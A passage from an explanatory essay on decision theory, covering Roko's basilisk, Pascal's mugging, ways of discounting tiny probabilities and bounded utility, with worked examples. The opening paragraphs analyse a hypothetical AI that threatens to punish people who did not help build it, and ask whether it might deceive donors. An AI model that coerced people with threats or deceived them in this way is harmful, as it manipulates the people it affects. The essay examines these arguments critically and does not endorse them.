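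RobbBB argues that even an AI of that kind would have no reason to punish anyone. People donate because they believe in the threat, so the AI does best if it is believed and then doesn't bother to carry out the threat. The player in Newcomb's problem can't do the same, because the predictor would foresee it. But a donor in 2010 couldn't predict the behavior of an AI that nobody had built. Her guess about the AI, and therefore her donation, would have been the same whatever it eventually did. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that for anything like the basilisk to work, a person would need to know more technical details about the AI than anyone on Earth did.

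A commenter objected that an AI that deceives donors is in effect taking both boxes, although Roko's argument assumes that it would take only one. RobbBB replied that Newcomb's problem stipulates that nobody can fool the predictor. Without that stipulation, a player who could fool the predictor would prefer to take both the million and the $1,000. This seems right, but the reply then depends on people being poor at predicting the AI. It would be weaker if, for example, the designers published a program that reliably carried out its threats and donors could check this before deciding.

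RationalWiki's article suggests that the AI might hesitate to punish people because it could never be sure that it wasn't in a simulation, run by a more powerful AI to see how it treats them. This counter-hypothesis has the same weakness as the others, since the AI could equally well imagine a more powerful AI that approves of punishment.

### Ignoring threats as a policy

In the original discussion, Yudkowsky answered that people should accept mutually beneficial bargains with distant AIs and ignore all attempts at blackmail. An AI has no reason to threaten someone who will never respond to threats.

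Suppose a donation is worth B to the AI and punishing someone who doesn't donate costs it K. Let q₀ be the probability that a person donates if the AI has no policy of punishing people, and q₁ the probability that she donates if it has one. The AI's expected gain from the policy is

(q₁ − q₀)B − (1 − q₁)K

If someone ignores threats, q₁ equals q₀, so the first term is zero and the AI can only lose by threatening her. If she might give in, the first term is positive, and a large enough B makes the threat worthwhile.

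This protects her only if the AI's treatment of her depends on her own policy. Imagine 1,000 people who would not otherwise donate, of whom ten would give in to a threat. If B is 1,000 and K is 1, an AI that has to treat everyone alike gains 10 × 1,000 − 990 × 1 = 9,010 by punishing everyone who refuses. The 990 who refused would suffer because the other ten gave in. An AI that could tell them apart would threaten only the ten and would never have to punish anyone. RationalWiki's article similarly compares the basilisk to a voodoo doll, which works only on people who believe in it.

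The article argues that an AI that can't predict your refusal doesn't have a good enough copy of you to harm you. That is a fair answer to a threat against copies, but an AI that punishes living people doesn't need a copy.

The commenter on RobbBB's post who objected that a deceptive AI would be taking both boxes also doubted that people can reliably commit themselves to refusing. The commenter added that even if they can, the blackmailer might commit itself beforehand to ignoring their commitment, and an AI that reasons in Roko's way might be able to do this before it exists. RobbBB accepted that people sometimes give in to blackmail, but saw no principle of rationality that requires them to. He also acknowledged that nobody had formally shown which decision theories can resist this kind of blackmail. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* finds the usual reasons for dismissing such threats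 inconclusive, but notes that most LessWrong users seem to dismiss them.

Some people would rather give up a decision theory than obey the basilisk. One commenter said that if a decision theory implied that he should take the basilisk seriously, he would count this against the theory, just as he would reject a clever proof of God's existence even if he couldn't find the flaw.

A policy of ignoring threats works only against an AI that punishes people to influence them. AM tortures its victims out of hatred, and it would have that motive even if no one ever responded to a threat.

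## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Someone who can't show that Roko's basilisk and an opposing AI exactly balance may still say that both are too improbable to affect her choices. This policy, threshold discounting, treats outcomes below some small probability as having probability zero when she chooses. Philosophers also call it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli. She can still keep her credences above zero, as Cromwell's rule requires. A mugger can't overcome the policy by promising more, because the size of a promise doesn't affect whether she ignores it. But the obvious ways of stating the policy lead to strange choices, and fixing them tends to create new problems.

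### How the rule works

Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, sets out a simple version. ("De minimis" comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.) The reasoner picks a threshold t. For each act A, she removes every outcome O whose probability given that act is below t. She then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, R, so that they add up to 1 again, and calculates

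value of A = Σ (P(O | A) / R) × u(O)

where the sum runs over the outcomes that remain.

Smith imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that would kill several billion people if he refuses. If the threat has a one in a billion chance of being genuine, refusing leads to several deaths in expectation. If Smith ignores probabilities below one in a million, he can leave the strike out of the calculation and keep his wallet.

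The rule also helps with an everyday choice. Some people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to spare any number of others a mild headache. If every headache is equally bad, expected utility theory can represent this view only by making the death infinitely bad. Driving to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend is then infinitely bad in expectation, because it might cause a fatal accident. Under threshold discounting, the driver may go, because the probability of such an accident is small enough to ignore.

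People have suggested very different thresholds. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. He reasoned that such a man doesn't worry about dying that day, so nobody needs to worry about anything less likely. The twentieth-century mathematician Émile Borel chose one in a million for matters on a human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ for the Earth as a whole and 10⁻⁵⁰ for the universe.

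Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* explains how Monton, who revived Bernoulli's rule, worked out his own threshold from the St Petersburg game. He would pay $50 to play, even if extra money never became less useful to him. Each flip adds one dollar to the expected value, so he must be counting fifty flips and ignoring the rest, which puts his threshold between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹, or very roughly one in two quadrillion. The table shows what the game is worth under each proposal.

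| Threshold | Last flip that counts | Approximate value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 10⁻⁴ | 13th | $13 |
| Borel, human scale, 10⁻⁶ | 19th | $19 |
| Borel, scale of the Earth, 10⁻¹⁵ | 49th | $49 |
| Monton, between 1/2⁵⁰ and 1/2⁵¹ | 50th | $50 |
| Borel, scale of the universe, 10⁻⁵⁰ | 166th | $166 |

### Arguments for a threshold

Monton's main argument is that people live only once. Someone who maximises expected utility may choose an act that will very probably make her life go badly, and she won't get enough further lives for the gamble to pay off. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, illustrates this with a choice between 990 units of value for certain and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of 1,000,000 and a 99.9% chance of losing 10. The gamble has the higher expected value, 990.01, but a person who can take it only once might reasonably care more about what will probably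 happen. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that there should be a cut-off, since a 0.1% chance is too large to be ignored under any of the thresholds in the table.

Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that every rule for a practical activity allows some margin of error. A builder's plan might call for a board 10.5 cm wide, but a board two millimetres wider or narrower works equally well. Decision theory also guides a practical activity, so he concludes that it should allow a margin of error too. On his view, for any gamble in any decision, a fully rational person need not consider outcomes whose probability is below some threshold greater than zero.

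The builder's margin depends on facts about the building, such as which widths the screws can hold. No similar fact shows that ignoring a one-in-a-billion outcome is harmless, especially if that outcome is the end of the world. Rethink Priorities therefore worries that the argument is circular because it assumes that leaving out improbable outcomes makes a decision no worse.

Where to set the threshold has been a problem for the proposal since Bernoulli. Monton replies that each person can have her own threshold, as long as she uses the same one everywhere, and can find it by working backwards from cases where she is confident about what to do. Pruss (2017), in *Natural Law decision theory*, gives two such cases: an hour on an uncomfortable chair may not be worth a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of any finite length of bliss, but it is worth a 45% chance of 1,000 years of bliss.

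Clear cases like these leave an enormous gap, and disputed cases often fall inside it. Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, below Monton's threshold, so Monton would keep his wallet. Balfour's descendant of Pascal first gave the story about the plague and the brewery a credence of 10⁻¹⁵, just above the threshold, so Monton would have to count it. Both figures were guesses, and nobody could defend the tenfold difference between them.

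### When every outcome falls below the threshold

In *How to discount small probabilities*, Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars between −1 and some large number N. If there are two million possible results, the player can lose at most $1 and wins about $1 million on average, so she should obviously play. But each result has a probability of one in two million. If she ignores every result with a probability below one in a million, she has nothing left to average.

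She could instead remove outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but then she has to choose which ones. Removing only the losses and smallest prizes would make the lottery look slightly better than it is, and removing the largest prizes would make it look slightly worse.

The same difficulty arises when someone describes ordinary risks in more detail. Martin Smith considers drilling into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, and half of these have blue asbestos and half brown. With a threshold of one in 15,000, he must consider the risk of releasing asbestos dust. But if he lists the two colours separately, each has a probability of one in 20,000 and he may ignore both. Listing them separately therefore changes whether he may drill, even though the colour doesn't affect how harmful the dust is.

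Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this problem partition sensitivity because it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Pascal's Mugging* notes that a 1-in-100 risk of human extinction per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Rethink Priorities applies the same reasoning to seat belts. The chance of a crash on a short drive might be 1 in 100,000, but the chance of a crash during any particular inch is far lower. Someone who considered each inch separately would never wear a seat belt.

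Always using the most detailed description doesn't solve this problem. If Smith specified the exact quantity of plaster, wood and concrete that his drill might release, he could distinguish millions of outcomes, each with a probability below the threshold. Another proposal is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome of the same act. This rule ignores none of the results of Pruss's lottery, since they are all equally likely. But if someone divides the outcomes of any act finely enough to make them all about equally likely, the rule ignores nothing and gives the same answer as expected utility.

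### Choices below the threshold

Ignoring an outcome also removes any reason to choose between options that differ only in that outcome. Rethink Priorities imagines an asteroid on course to destroy all life on Earth and a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. Someone can fire the missile with or without the prospect of a $1 billion reward for success. She should prefer the chance of a reward, but if she ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, she values both options equally.

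She could break the tie by refusing any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. But this rule doesn't tell her which of two free launchers to take if one has a 1-in-a-billion chance of success and the other has half that chance, because both have the same possible payoffs. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Martin Smith considers a broader tiebreaker that settles both cases by choosing the tied option with the highest ordinary expected utility.

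Tiebreakers work only when two options are exactly tied. If the better launcher costs one cent more, she buys the cheaper one, even though doing so halves humanity's chance of survival. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) makes the general objection that tiebreakers fail when one option is almost, but not quite, better in every respect.

### Risks that add up

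Suppose a delivery company could spend a penny before each trip on a brake check, and that skipping the check creates a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of killing a pedestrian. With a threshold of one in a million, the company ignores the risk and saves the penny. After two million trips, the probability of at least one death is

1 − (1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷)²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63

The company has saved $20,000 and should expect to have killed one person. It followed the rule correctly every time.

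One reply is to apply the threshold to policies instead of single choices. The policy of never checking the brakes has a 63% chance of killing someone, so the company can't ignore that risk. Pruss recommends applying the threshold to policies for someone who lives forever and keeps turning down the same small chance of a gigantic benefit. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that people should wear seat belts because their lifetime risk from car crashes is about 1 in 100, however small the risk on a single trip.

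It is less clear which choices to consider together when different people make them. The philosopher Richard Chappell supposes that a billion people could each make a moderate sacrifice that independently reduces the risk from the asteroid by one in a billion. If each person ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody acts and everyone dies. Kosonen suggests that people should consider such choices collectively and ignore an outcome only if its total probability is below the threshold. With a billion independent missiles, the chance of at least one hit is again about 63%, so everyone should fire.

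Kosonen's suggestion doesn't require people to pay the mugger, because their chances of success aren't independent. They all depend on whether he has magic powers. Even if a googolplex people paid him, the probability that any of them would receive the promised happiness would remain tiny. This is the best reason for treating the mugger differently from a brake check, and it applies regardless of which probability is lower.

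Considering choices together reduces the number of risks that the threshold rule ignores. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want long series of moral decisions to follow expected value consistently, and that this preference should guide each decision. A defender of thresholds can accept much of this and still refuse Pascal's mugger, but her threshold then matters only for risks that stay unlikely even over many repeated choices.

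In a 2016 reply to Nicholas Smith, Yoaav Isaacs argued that probabilities can't rationally be neglected at all, because neglecting them means either choosing dominated options or accepting arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. To illustrate the second problem, suppose a wheel has two million equally likely numbers, and someone offers a woman a penny to agree to die if it stops at 1, another penny if it stops at 2, and so on for every number. If she ignores probabilities below one in a million, each offer looks like a free penny, but accepting them all means certain death in exchange for $20,000.

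In his reply, Smith took Isaacs's argument to involve decisions with infinitely many parts, and questioned whether such decisions were legitimate. He also denied that the implication was undesirable. The finite wheel is easier to answer if she hears all the offers at once, because accepting them all is a single policy that leads to certain death. If they arrive one at a time and she doesn't know how many will follow, she needs to keep track of the risks she has already accepted, so her willingness to take another one-in-two-million risk depends on her past choices.

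### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas consider the usual version of threshold discounting fatally flawed, and propose a version they call tail discounting. It looks at how extreme an outcome is compared with the others, not at the probability of that outcome alone. For a threshold ε,

- a payoff is in the left tail if the probability of getting that payoff or a worse one is below ε
- a payoff is in the right tail if the probability of getting that payoff or a better one is below ε
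- any other payoff is normal.

One gamble is better than another if its expected value given a normal payoff is higher. If those expected values are equal, the better gamble is the one with the higher expected value given an extreme payoff.

Take the following gamble and a threshold of 1%.

| Payoff | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lose $1,000 | 0.5% | Left tail |
| $0 | 49.5% | Normal |
| Win $10 | 49.5% | Normal |
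| Win $1 million | 0.5% | Right tail |

The ordinary expected value is −5 + 0 + 4.95 + 5,000 = $4,999.95. Tail discounting leaves out the first and last rows. The two normal payoffs are equally likely, so under tail discounting the gamble is worth (0 + 10)/2 = $5, and a person who follows this rule should prefer $6 for certain.

The method also works for Pruss's lottery. With a threshold of one in a million, it removes about one result at each end and leaves the average at about $1 million. Dividing a payoff into several equally good versions makes no difference, because the method adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good or at least as bad. Smith therefore has to consider the asbestos whether or not he mentions its colour.

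Pruss's own proposal is similar, but keeps the extreme outcomes and changes their values. He finds the smallest value T such that the chance of doing better than T is at most ε/2, and counts every outcome above T as worth T. He does the same at the lower end. In the gamble above, a threshold of 1% changes the $1 million prize to $10 and the $1,000 loss to $0. The gamble then has a 50% chance of paying $10, so it is again worth $5.

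Both methods still have a sharp cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas compare a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a chance of creating a single life. If the first chance is one trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is one trillionth of a percent above it, tail discounting never ranks the first above the second. Chances just above the threshold create the opposite problem. With a threshold of 0.00001 and no upper limit on value, any certain benefit is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some larger one. Someone who finds it unreasonable to pursue long shots below the threshold will probably object just as much to pursuing those slightly above it. Making the threshold vague might soften the jump, but long shots above it could still outweigh certain benefits.

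### Fanatical verdicts or circular preferences

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that no precise version of the rule can succeed. A discounter needs a procedure that ignores muggings without ignoring lotteries like Pruss's. According to Cibinel, any such procedure leads either to fanatical verdicts much like the ones it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences.

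A constructed example shows how tail discounting can give a fanatical verdict. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and two projects each have a probability of saving 10³¹ lives that is 10⁻²⁰ below the threshold. If the first project doesn't save 10³¹ lives, it is certain to save 1,000. The second has an additional 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives, and otherwise saves nobody.

Tail discounting leaves out the possibility of saving 10³¹ lives because it is in the right tail of both projects. The chance of saving 10³⁰ lives or more with the second project is exactly one in a million, so 10³⁰ counts as a normal payoff. The second project is therefore worth about 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives, and the first only 1,000. Like expected value, tail discounting favors giving up 1,000 almost certain lives for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰. A defender could point out that the second project's total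 chance of an enormous success reaches the threshold, but the first project has nearly the same chance.

To avoid this result, someone could compare options two at a time and ignore any difference between them whose total probability is below the threshold. She would then ignore the 10⁻²⁰ chance and save the 1,000 lives. But this method can produce circular preferences. Suppose a wheel has a 6 × 10⁻⁷ chance of stopping on red and the same chance of stopping on blue.

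| Option | Red | Blue | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| B | −$1 billion | $1 | $1 |
| C | −$1 billion | −$1 billion | $2 |

- B is better than A, because the only loss has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is below one in a million.
- C is better than B, because they differ by $1 billion only on blue, which again has a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁷.
- A is better than C, because C loses $1 billion with a total probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. This is above the threshold and makes the expected loss about $1,200.

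She prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If she starts with A and pays a cent for each swap, she ends up with A again and has lost three cents. This is a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss.

### Money pumps without circles

Avoiding circular preferences doesn't remove every money pump. Kosonen shows that discounters can also lose money because they violate Independence, von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that mixing the same third option, with the same probability, into both sides of a comparison shouldn't change which side is preferred.

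Suppose a woman ignores probabilities below one in a million, and a ticket has a 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ chance of winning $1 billion. She values the ticket at about $1,500, so she prefers it to $1. Now suppose she receives whichever one she chooses only if a coin lands heads. Her chance of winning the billion with the ticket falls to 7.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below her threshold, so she values that option at nothing. She values the chance of getting $1 at 50 cents, so the coin toss has reversed her preference.

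A trader can exploit this in two steps. Before the toss, he charges her 10 cents to swap an arrangement that would give her the ticket on heads for one that would give her $1 on heads. If the coin lands heads, he offers her the ticket back for the dollar and another 10 cents, and she accepts. She now has what she would have had without trading, but is 20 cents poorer. If the coin lands tails, she gets nothing and has lost 10 cents.

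She could avoid this trap by looking ahead, since paying for the first swap is pointless if she knows she will buy the ticket back. She could also resolve to keep the dollar and refuse the second trade, although by then she would prefer the ticket. Kosonen examines several policies for avoiding exploitation, including resolute choice, and still considers this money pump a difficult challenge for discounters. It isn't obvious that expected utility does better overall. Pruss claims that people who don't discount tiny chances can be exploited in a different way, through a series of deals over time that makes two people jointly lose money.

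### Risks that would need a special explanation

Some philosophers respond to these problems by replacing the numerical threshold with a test of what a person has reason to take seriously. Martin Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, even if other outcomes of the same probability still count. For Smith, an outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If someone dies in a crash on a short drive, there must be such an explanation, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian running into the road. But a particular ticket winning a fair lottery with a million tickets needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to win.

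Smith's theory explains an intuition that a numerical threshold can't explain. Most people would drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend, but they wouldn't get them by entering an innocent person in a lottery with a one-in-a-billion chance of death, even though the drive is more likely to kill someone. The theory permits them to ignore the risk of a death on the road but not the risk of a death in the lottery.

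Smith gives each possibility a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal. The degree of "A or B" is the lower of A's and B's degrees, since explaining either one is enough to explain why "A or B" is true. So if one ticket in a lottery must win and all are equally normal winners, each ticket's winning has degree 0. It also follows that if a risk counts, at least one of its parts counts, however it is divided. Smith then removes the abnormal outcomes and calculates expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the rest.

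The theory lets a person ignore the mugger, because a stranger having magic powers would need a great deal of explanation. But it doesn't seem to help with the St Petersburg game. Thirty tails in a row is no more abnormal than any other sequence of thirty flips, so every prize still counts and the expected value is still infinite.

Smith also describes a difficulty with risks that add up. Suppose that 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof will collapse if any one of them fails. Inspectors have checked each support, so a failure would be abnormal. It is just as abnormal for at least one support to fail as for a single support to fail, so a person might be allowed to ignore the risk of collapse. But if each support has an independent 2% chance of failing, the roof has a 33% chance of collapsing. Choosing a stricter threshold just for this case would be ad hoc. Smith argues in *Privileged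 Worlds, Additivity and Maximal Risk* (2026) that reinterpreting what counts as a maximal risk can partly answer this objection.

Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object that the theory lets people ignore dangers that would be cheap to prevent or extremely severe. One of their examples is Lyme disease, which may cause no symptoms at first. Smith replies that abnormality depends on a person's evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the disease when booking a holiday, but finding a bite could change that. Another example is a high level of radon, a radioactive gas, in building materials. Smith says that knowing the average level is low doesn't make a high level abnormal, but a thorough test that found nothing would.

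He accepts that people may sometimes ignore extremely severe outcomes, such as the nuclear war in Balfour's story about choosing a grocery shop. His theory also permits them to follow ordinary expected utility. It therefore permits a person to refuse the mugger but doesn't show that paying him is irrational.

### Ignoring what one knows to be false

A related proposal uses knowledge instead of abnormality. Before calculating, a person removes every possibility that conflicts with something she knows. If she knows that the stranger has no magic powers, she gives his promise no weight, however large it is. Frank Hong developed a decision theory along these lines and applied it to the St Petersburg game. If a player can know that the coin won't land tails a thousand times in a row, she excludes the larger prizes, and the game has a finite value. Tomi Francis and Kosonen have explored a similar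 way of ignoring outlandish possibilities.

The proposal fits how people ordinarily justify their decisions, since "I know he's lying" is a natural reason for refusing to pay a mugger. But it depends on two disputed claims about knowledge. The first is that a person can know something that has a small chance of being false. Otherwise, people rarely know that a mugger is lying, and the rule would rarely apply. The second is that a person can know that a very unlikely outcome of a chance process won't happen. Many philosophers deny that someone can know before a lottery draw that her ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. If they are right, it is hard to see how a St Petersburg player could know that a fair coin won't produce a particular long run of tails.

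Appealing to knowledge also leads to difficulty when risks add up. Suppose the delivery company knows before each trip that nobody will die on that trip, and that anyone who knows each of several facts also knows them all together. Then the company knows that nobody will die in two million trips, yet the probability of at least one death is 63%. Someone could deny that the company knows this about any of the trips, or deny that knowing each fact always means knowing them all together. In the second case, the company may ignore the danger on each trip but not over the whole series, which is the same problem the numerical threshold had.

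### When evidence can't fix the probability

Rethink Priorities bases its case for ignoring small probabilities on the limits of evidence. It distinguishes a known chance, such as the 1/2¹⁰⁰ chance that a fair coin lands tails a hundred times in a row, from a credence that mostly reflects ignorance about how the world works. Nobody has a model in which one mugger in a billion tells the truth. People give a figure like that because they can imagine a few situations in which a mugger tells the truth and many more in which he doesn't.

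Evidence can be too imprecise to distinguish nearby probabilities. A forecaster may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Rethink Priorities argues that if the evidence shows only that a probability is between 0 and 1 in 900 million, a person may treat it as 0 when making a decision. For the same reason, she may treat a probability of 0.50001 as 0.5.

Monton had made a similar point. He calls very small probabilities "amorphous" and thinks people should avoid making life-changing decisions that a tiny adjustment to their estimates would reverse. Suppose a mugger promises someone $1 billion for their wallet, but a second mugger might come along and offer $2 billion if they still have it. Which offer is better depends on whether the chance of meeting the second mugger is more than half the chance that the first is honest, and no one can estimate either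 probability that accurately.

This account makes the threshold less arbitrary by tying it to how precise the evidence is. It also explains why the threshold can differ between decisions without any change in the principles of rational choice. But someone still has to decide how imprecise the evidence must be, and the account gives no reason to ignore the known chances in the St Petersburg game.

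It also doesn't explain why an uncertain probability should become 0 rather than another number in the range. If a missile's chance of stopping the asteroid is somewhere between 0 and 1 in 900 million, rounding down could let the asteroid kill everyone, while rounding up would only waste the price of a missile. Rethink Priorities accepts that a person should use a higher figure here, but finds rounding down more reasonable when acting and not acting both carry improbable dangers, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

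A person who follows this advice has to consider the stakes before deciding whether to ignore a probability. The mugger can then reply that a mistaken refusal would be vastly worse than losing a wallet, so she too should round up. To answer him, she has to point to comparable dangers in paying, such as the possibility that he is testing people and will punish those who give in. She only needs to be unable to tell from her evidence whether these dangers are more likely than his story, though they would have to be exactly as likely for the two to cancel out.

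## Putting an upper limit on value

Another way to stop the mugger is to limit the value of what he promises, rather than ignore its probability as threshold discounting does. A person has bounded utility if her utilities have an upper and a lower limit. If nothing is worth more than B, a probability p of any outcome adds at most p × B to expected utility. Once the mugger has promised something worth nearly B, he gains almost nothing by promising more.

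This goes further than Daniel Bernoulli's diminishing utility, because the logarithm rises more and more slowly but still passes every limit eventually.

### The mugger's offer on a bounded scale

A simple curve with an upper limit is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k)

where x is a number of extra happy days and k sets how quickly the curve flattens. It starts at 0, always rises and never reaches 1. For small x, it is close to x/k.

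Suppose Bostrom's Pascal has a k of 30,000 days, roughly a lifetime. His wallet is worth one happy day, or about 1/30,000 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. As before, his credence that the mugger will keep his promise is 10⁻¹⁶.

| Days promised | Utility if the promise is kept | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.632 | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 300,000 | 0.99995 | just under 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁸ | practically 1 | practically 10⁻¹⁶ |

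Raising the offer from 300,000 days to 3^^^^3 days would increase the expected gain by less than one part in 20,000. The wallet is worth over 300 billion times the expected gain from the best possible offer, so Pascal keeps it.

A limit also removes the problem in de Blanc's theorem. If every utility lies between −1 and 1, the terms p(f) × U(f(k)) can't add up to more than the probabilities do, so the sum converges. The limit also stops Menger's larger St Petersburg prizes from bringing the paradox back, because their utilities can't keep doubling.

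### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Kosonen points out that standard axioms for expected utility already imply an upper limit on value, so a limit need not be an ad hoc way to escape the mugger. The argument depends on the Continuity axiom.

Suppose utility has no upper limit. There are then prizes worth at least 2, 4, 8 units and so on. Let A be a gamble with a 1/2ⁿ chance of the nth prize, B a certain $2 and C a certain $1. A has infinite expected utility, so it is better than B, and B is better than C. But a gamble that gives A with any probability q above zero, and otherwise C, has an expected utility of

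q × ∞ + (1 − q) × u(C) = ∞

Every such gamble is better than B, but Continuity requires at least one to be worse. A similar argument with worse and worse outcomes gives a lower limit.

The proof needs a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem by itself covers only gambles with finitely many. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* therefore treats the extension to infinite gambles as a separate hypothesis about rationality. The statistician Leonard Savage used different axioms, which derive both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, an agent must satisfy an additional axiom when there are infinitely many outcomes.

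Changing Savage's axioms can remove the limit. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (1993) extends his approach to unbounded utility. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes a revision that accepts everything the original axioms accept, as well as unbounded utilities. It admits the St Petersburg game as a second-class gamble but excludes a version in which the prizes alternate between gains and losses. The post concludes that Savage's theorem reveals a flaw in his axioms rather than a truth about utility. The post does show that the limit depends on how a theory treats infinite gambles, but a revised theory still needs to specify how people should choose when they face one.

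Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, give an example of what can go wrong when value has no upper limit. Lin values each dollar equally and owns a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger across town offers her a ticket for a separate St Petersburg game, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The ride costs $50, less than the $100 she would receive, so she goes. On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still undecided, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum, including the $116 she would now get by trading. She goes home without trading, $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won.

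Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. This principle says that if one option is at least as good as another whatever the answer to some question, it is at least as good before one knows the answer. They argue that anyone who accepts the principle for questions with finitely many answers has nearly the same reasons to accept it for questions with infinitely many.

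Bounded utility satisfies the principle, but the principle doesn't require a limit. Lin could consistently value true love infinitely more than money. But as Kosonen explains, she can't have an endless series of prizes, each of which she values at least twice as much as the last. This restriction rules out the preferences that Bostrom's mugger exploits, though Kosonen notes in her later essay that people dispute whether we can learn much about finite cases from infinite ones.

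### Why risk aversion is not enough

Risk aversion does not guarantee that Pascal will refuse. In expected utility theory, a risk-averse person's utility curve flattens as the payoff grows, but it may still rise without limit. If Pascal values x days at √x, a promise of 10³⁴ days with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ has an expected utility of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁷ = 10. He hands over his wallet because its utility is only 1.

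The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory represents risk aversion by transforming probabilities rather than utilities. It uses a risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus the sum of each further step up in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well.

Suppose r(p) = p², and a rescue will save either 9 or 11 lives, depending on a coin toss. If each life has a utility of 1, the rescue is worth

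9 + r(1/2) × 2 = 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 9.5

so saving 10 lives for certain is better, although the expected number of lives is the same.

For a gamble that gives y with probability p and otherwise nothing, Buchak's formula reduces to r(p) × u(y). If r(p) = p², Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ gets a weight of 10⁻³², so the mugger has to promise far more, but he can do so if utility is unbounded. At one unit of utility per day, a promise of 10³³ days is worth 10 units after weighting, so Pascal hands over a wallet worth 1. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that Buchak's theory is as reckless as ordinary expected utility theory unless utility has an upper limit. The only other way to avoid this is to make r(p) zero or infinitesimal when p is small, which leads to tail discounting.

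### When more lives hardly count

The main drawback of an upper limit appears when an outcome is already close to it. With the same curve applied to lives saved and k at 10 billion, saving 100 billion people for certain has a utility of 0.99995. A 99.99% chance of saving 10³⁰ people has a utility of at most 0.9999, so the certain rescue ranks higher, and it still would however many more people the riskier option could save.

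Beckstead and Thomas give an example that involves only a coin toss.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, A is better, because one second of misery outweighs all the extra years. In Kosonen's version, a chance of one more person having a headache outweighs an equal chance of an enormous number of additional happy lives.

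Defenders of bounded utility can reply that it never recommends saving fewer people when outcomes are certain, because the utility curve always rises. They can also separate utility from value. Beckstead and Thomas allow that 10⁸⁰ happy years could be vastly more valuable than 10¹⁰ but have only slightly more utility, if utility also reflects an attitude to risk. This makes the theory more coherent, but someone who chooses A still gives up the extra years to avoid a possible second of misery.

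A better reply is that the limit can be set far above anything people normally choose between. If k is 10¹⁵ days, Bostrom's mugger can offer an expected utility of at most 10⁻¹⁶ for a wallet worth 10⁻¹⁵, so Pascal still refuses. Yet the curve is within 1% of a straight line for anything up to about 50 billion years, so the drawback is almost entirely theoretical for a person planning her own life. A high limit helps less if utility depends on the total good in the universe, including distant events, because that total may already be near the limit.

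### When more suffering hardly counts

A lower limit has the same effect on harm. Suppose the mirror image of the curve gives the utility of torture, with k at 10 billion victims. The certain torture of 100 billion people has a utility of −0.99995, and a 99.99% chance of torturing 10³⁰ people has an expected utility of about −0.9999. The second option therefore ranks higher, even though it makes vastly more torture almost certain and leaves only one chance in 10,000 of avoiding it.

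Kosonen also describes a coin toss that gives many people lives of suffering on heads and one person a lollipop on tails. Near a lower limit on value, one extra lollipop on tails can make up for a huge number of extra people suffering on heads. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit even less plausible than an upper one, because an additional year of misery doesn't seem less bad after many others.

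A defender could keep the upper limit and give up the lower one. This would protect her from promises but not from threats, such as the one the stranger makes in Yudkowsky's original story. She would also violate Continuity. She could instead put the lower limit far beyond any suffering that people could realistically cause or prevent. This avoids bad advice in practice, but she would still be committed to the same verdict about more extreme cases.

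### Better for no one and worse for some

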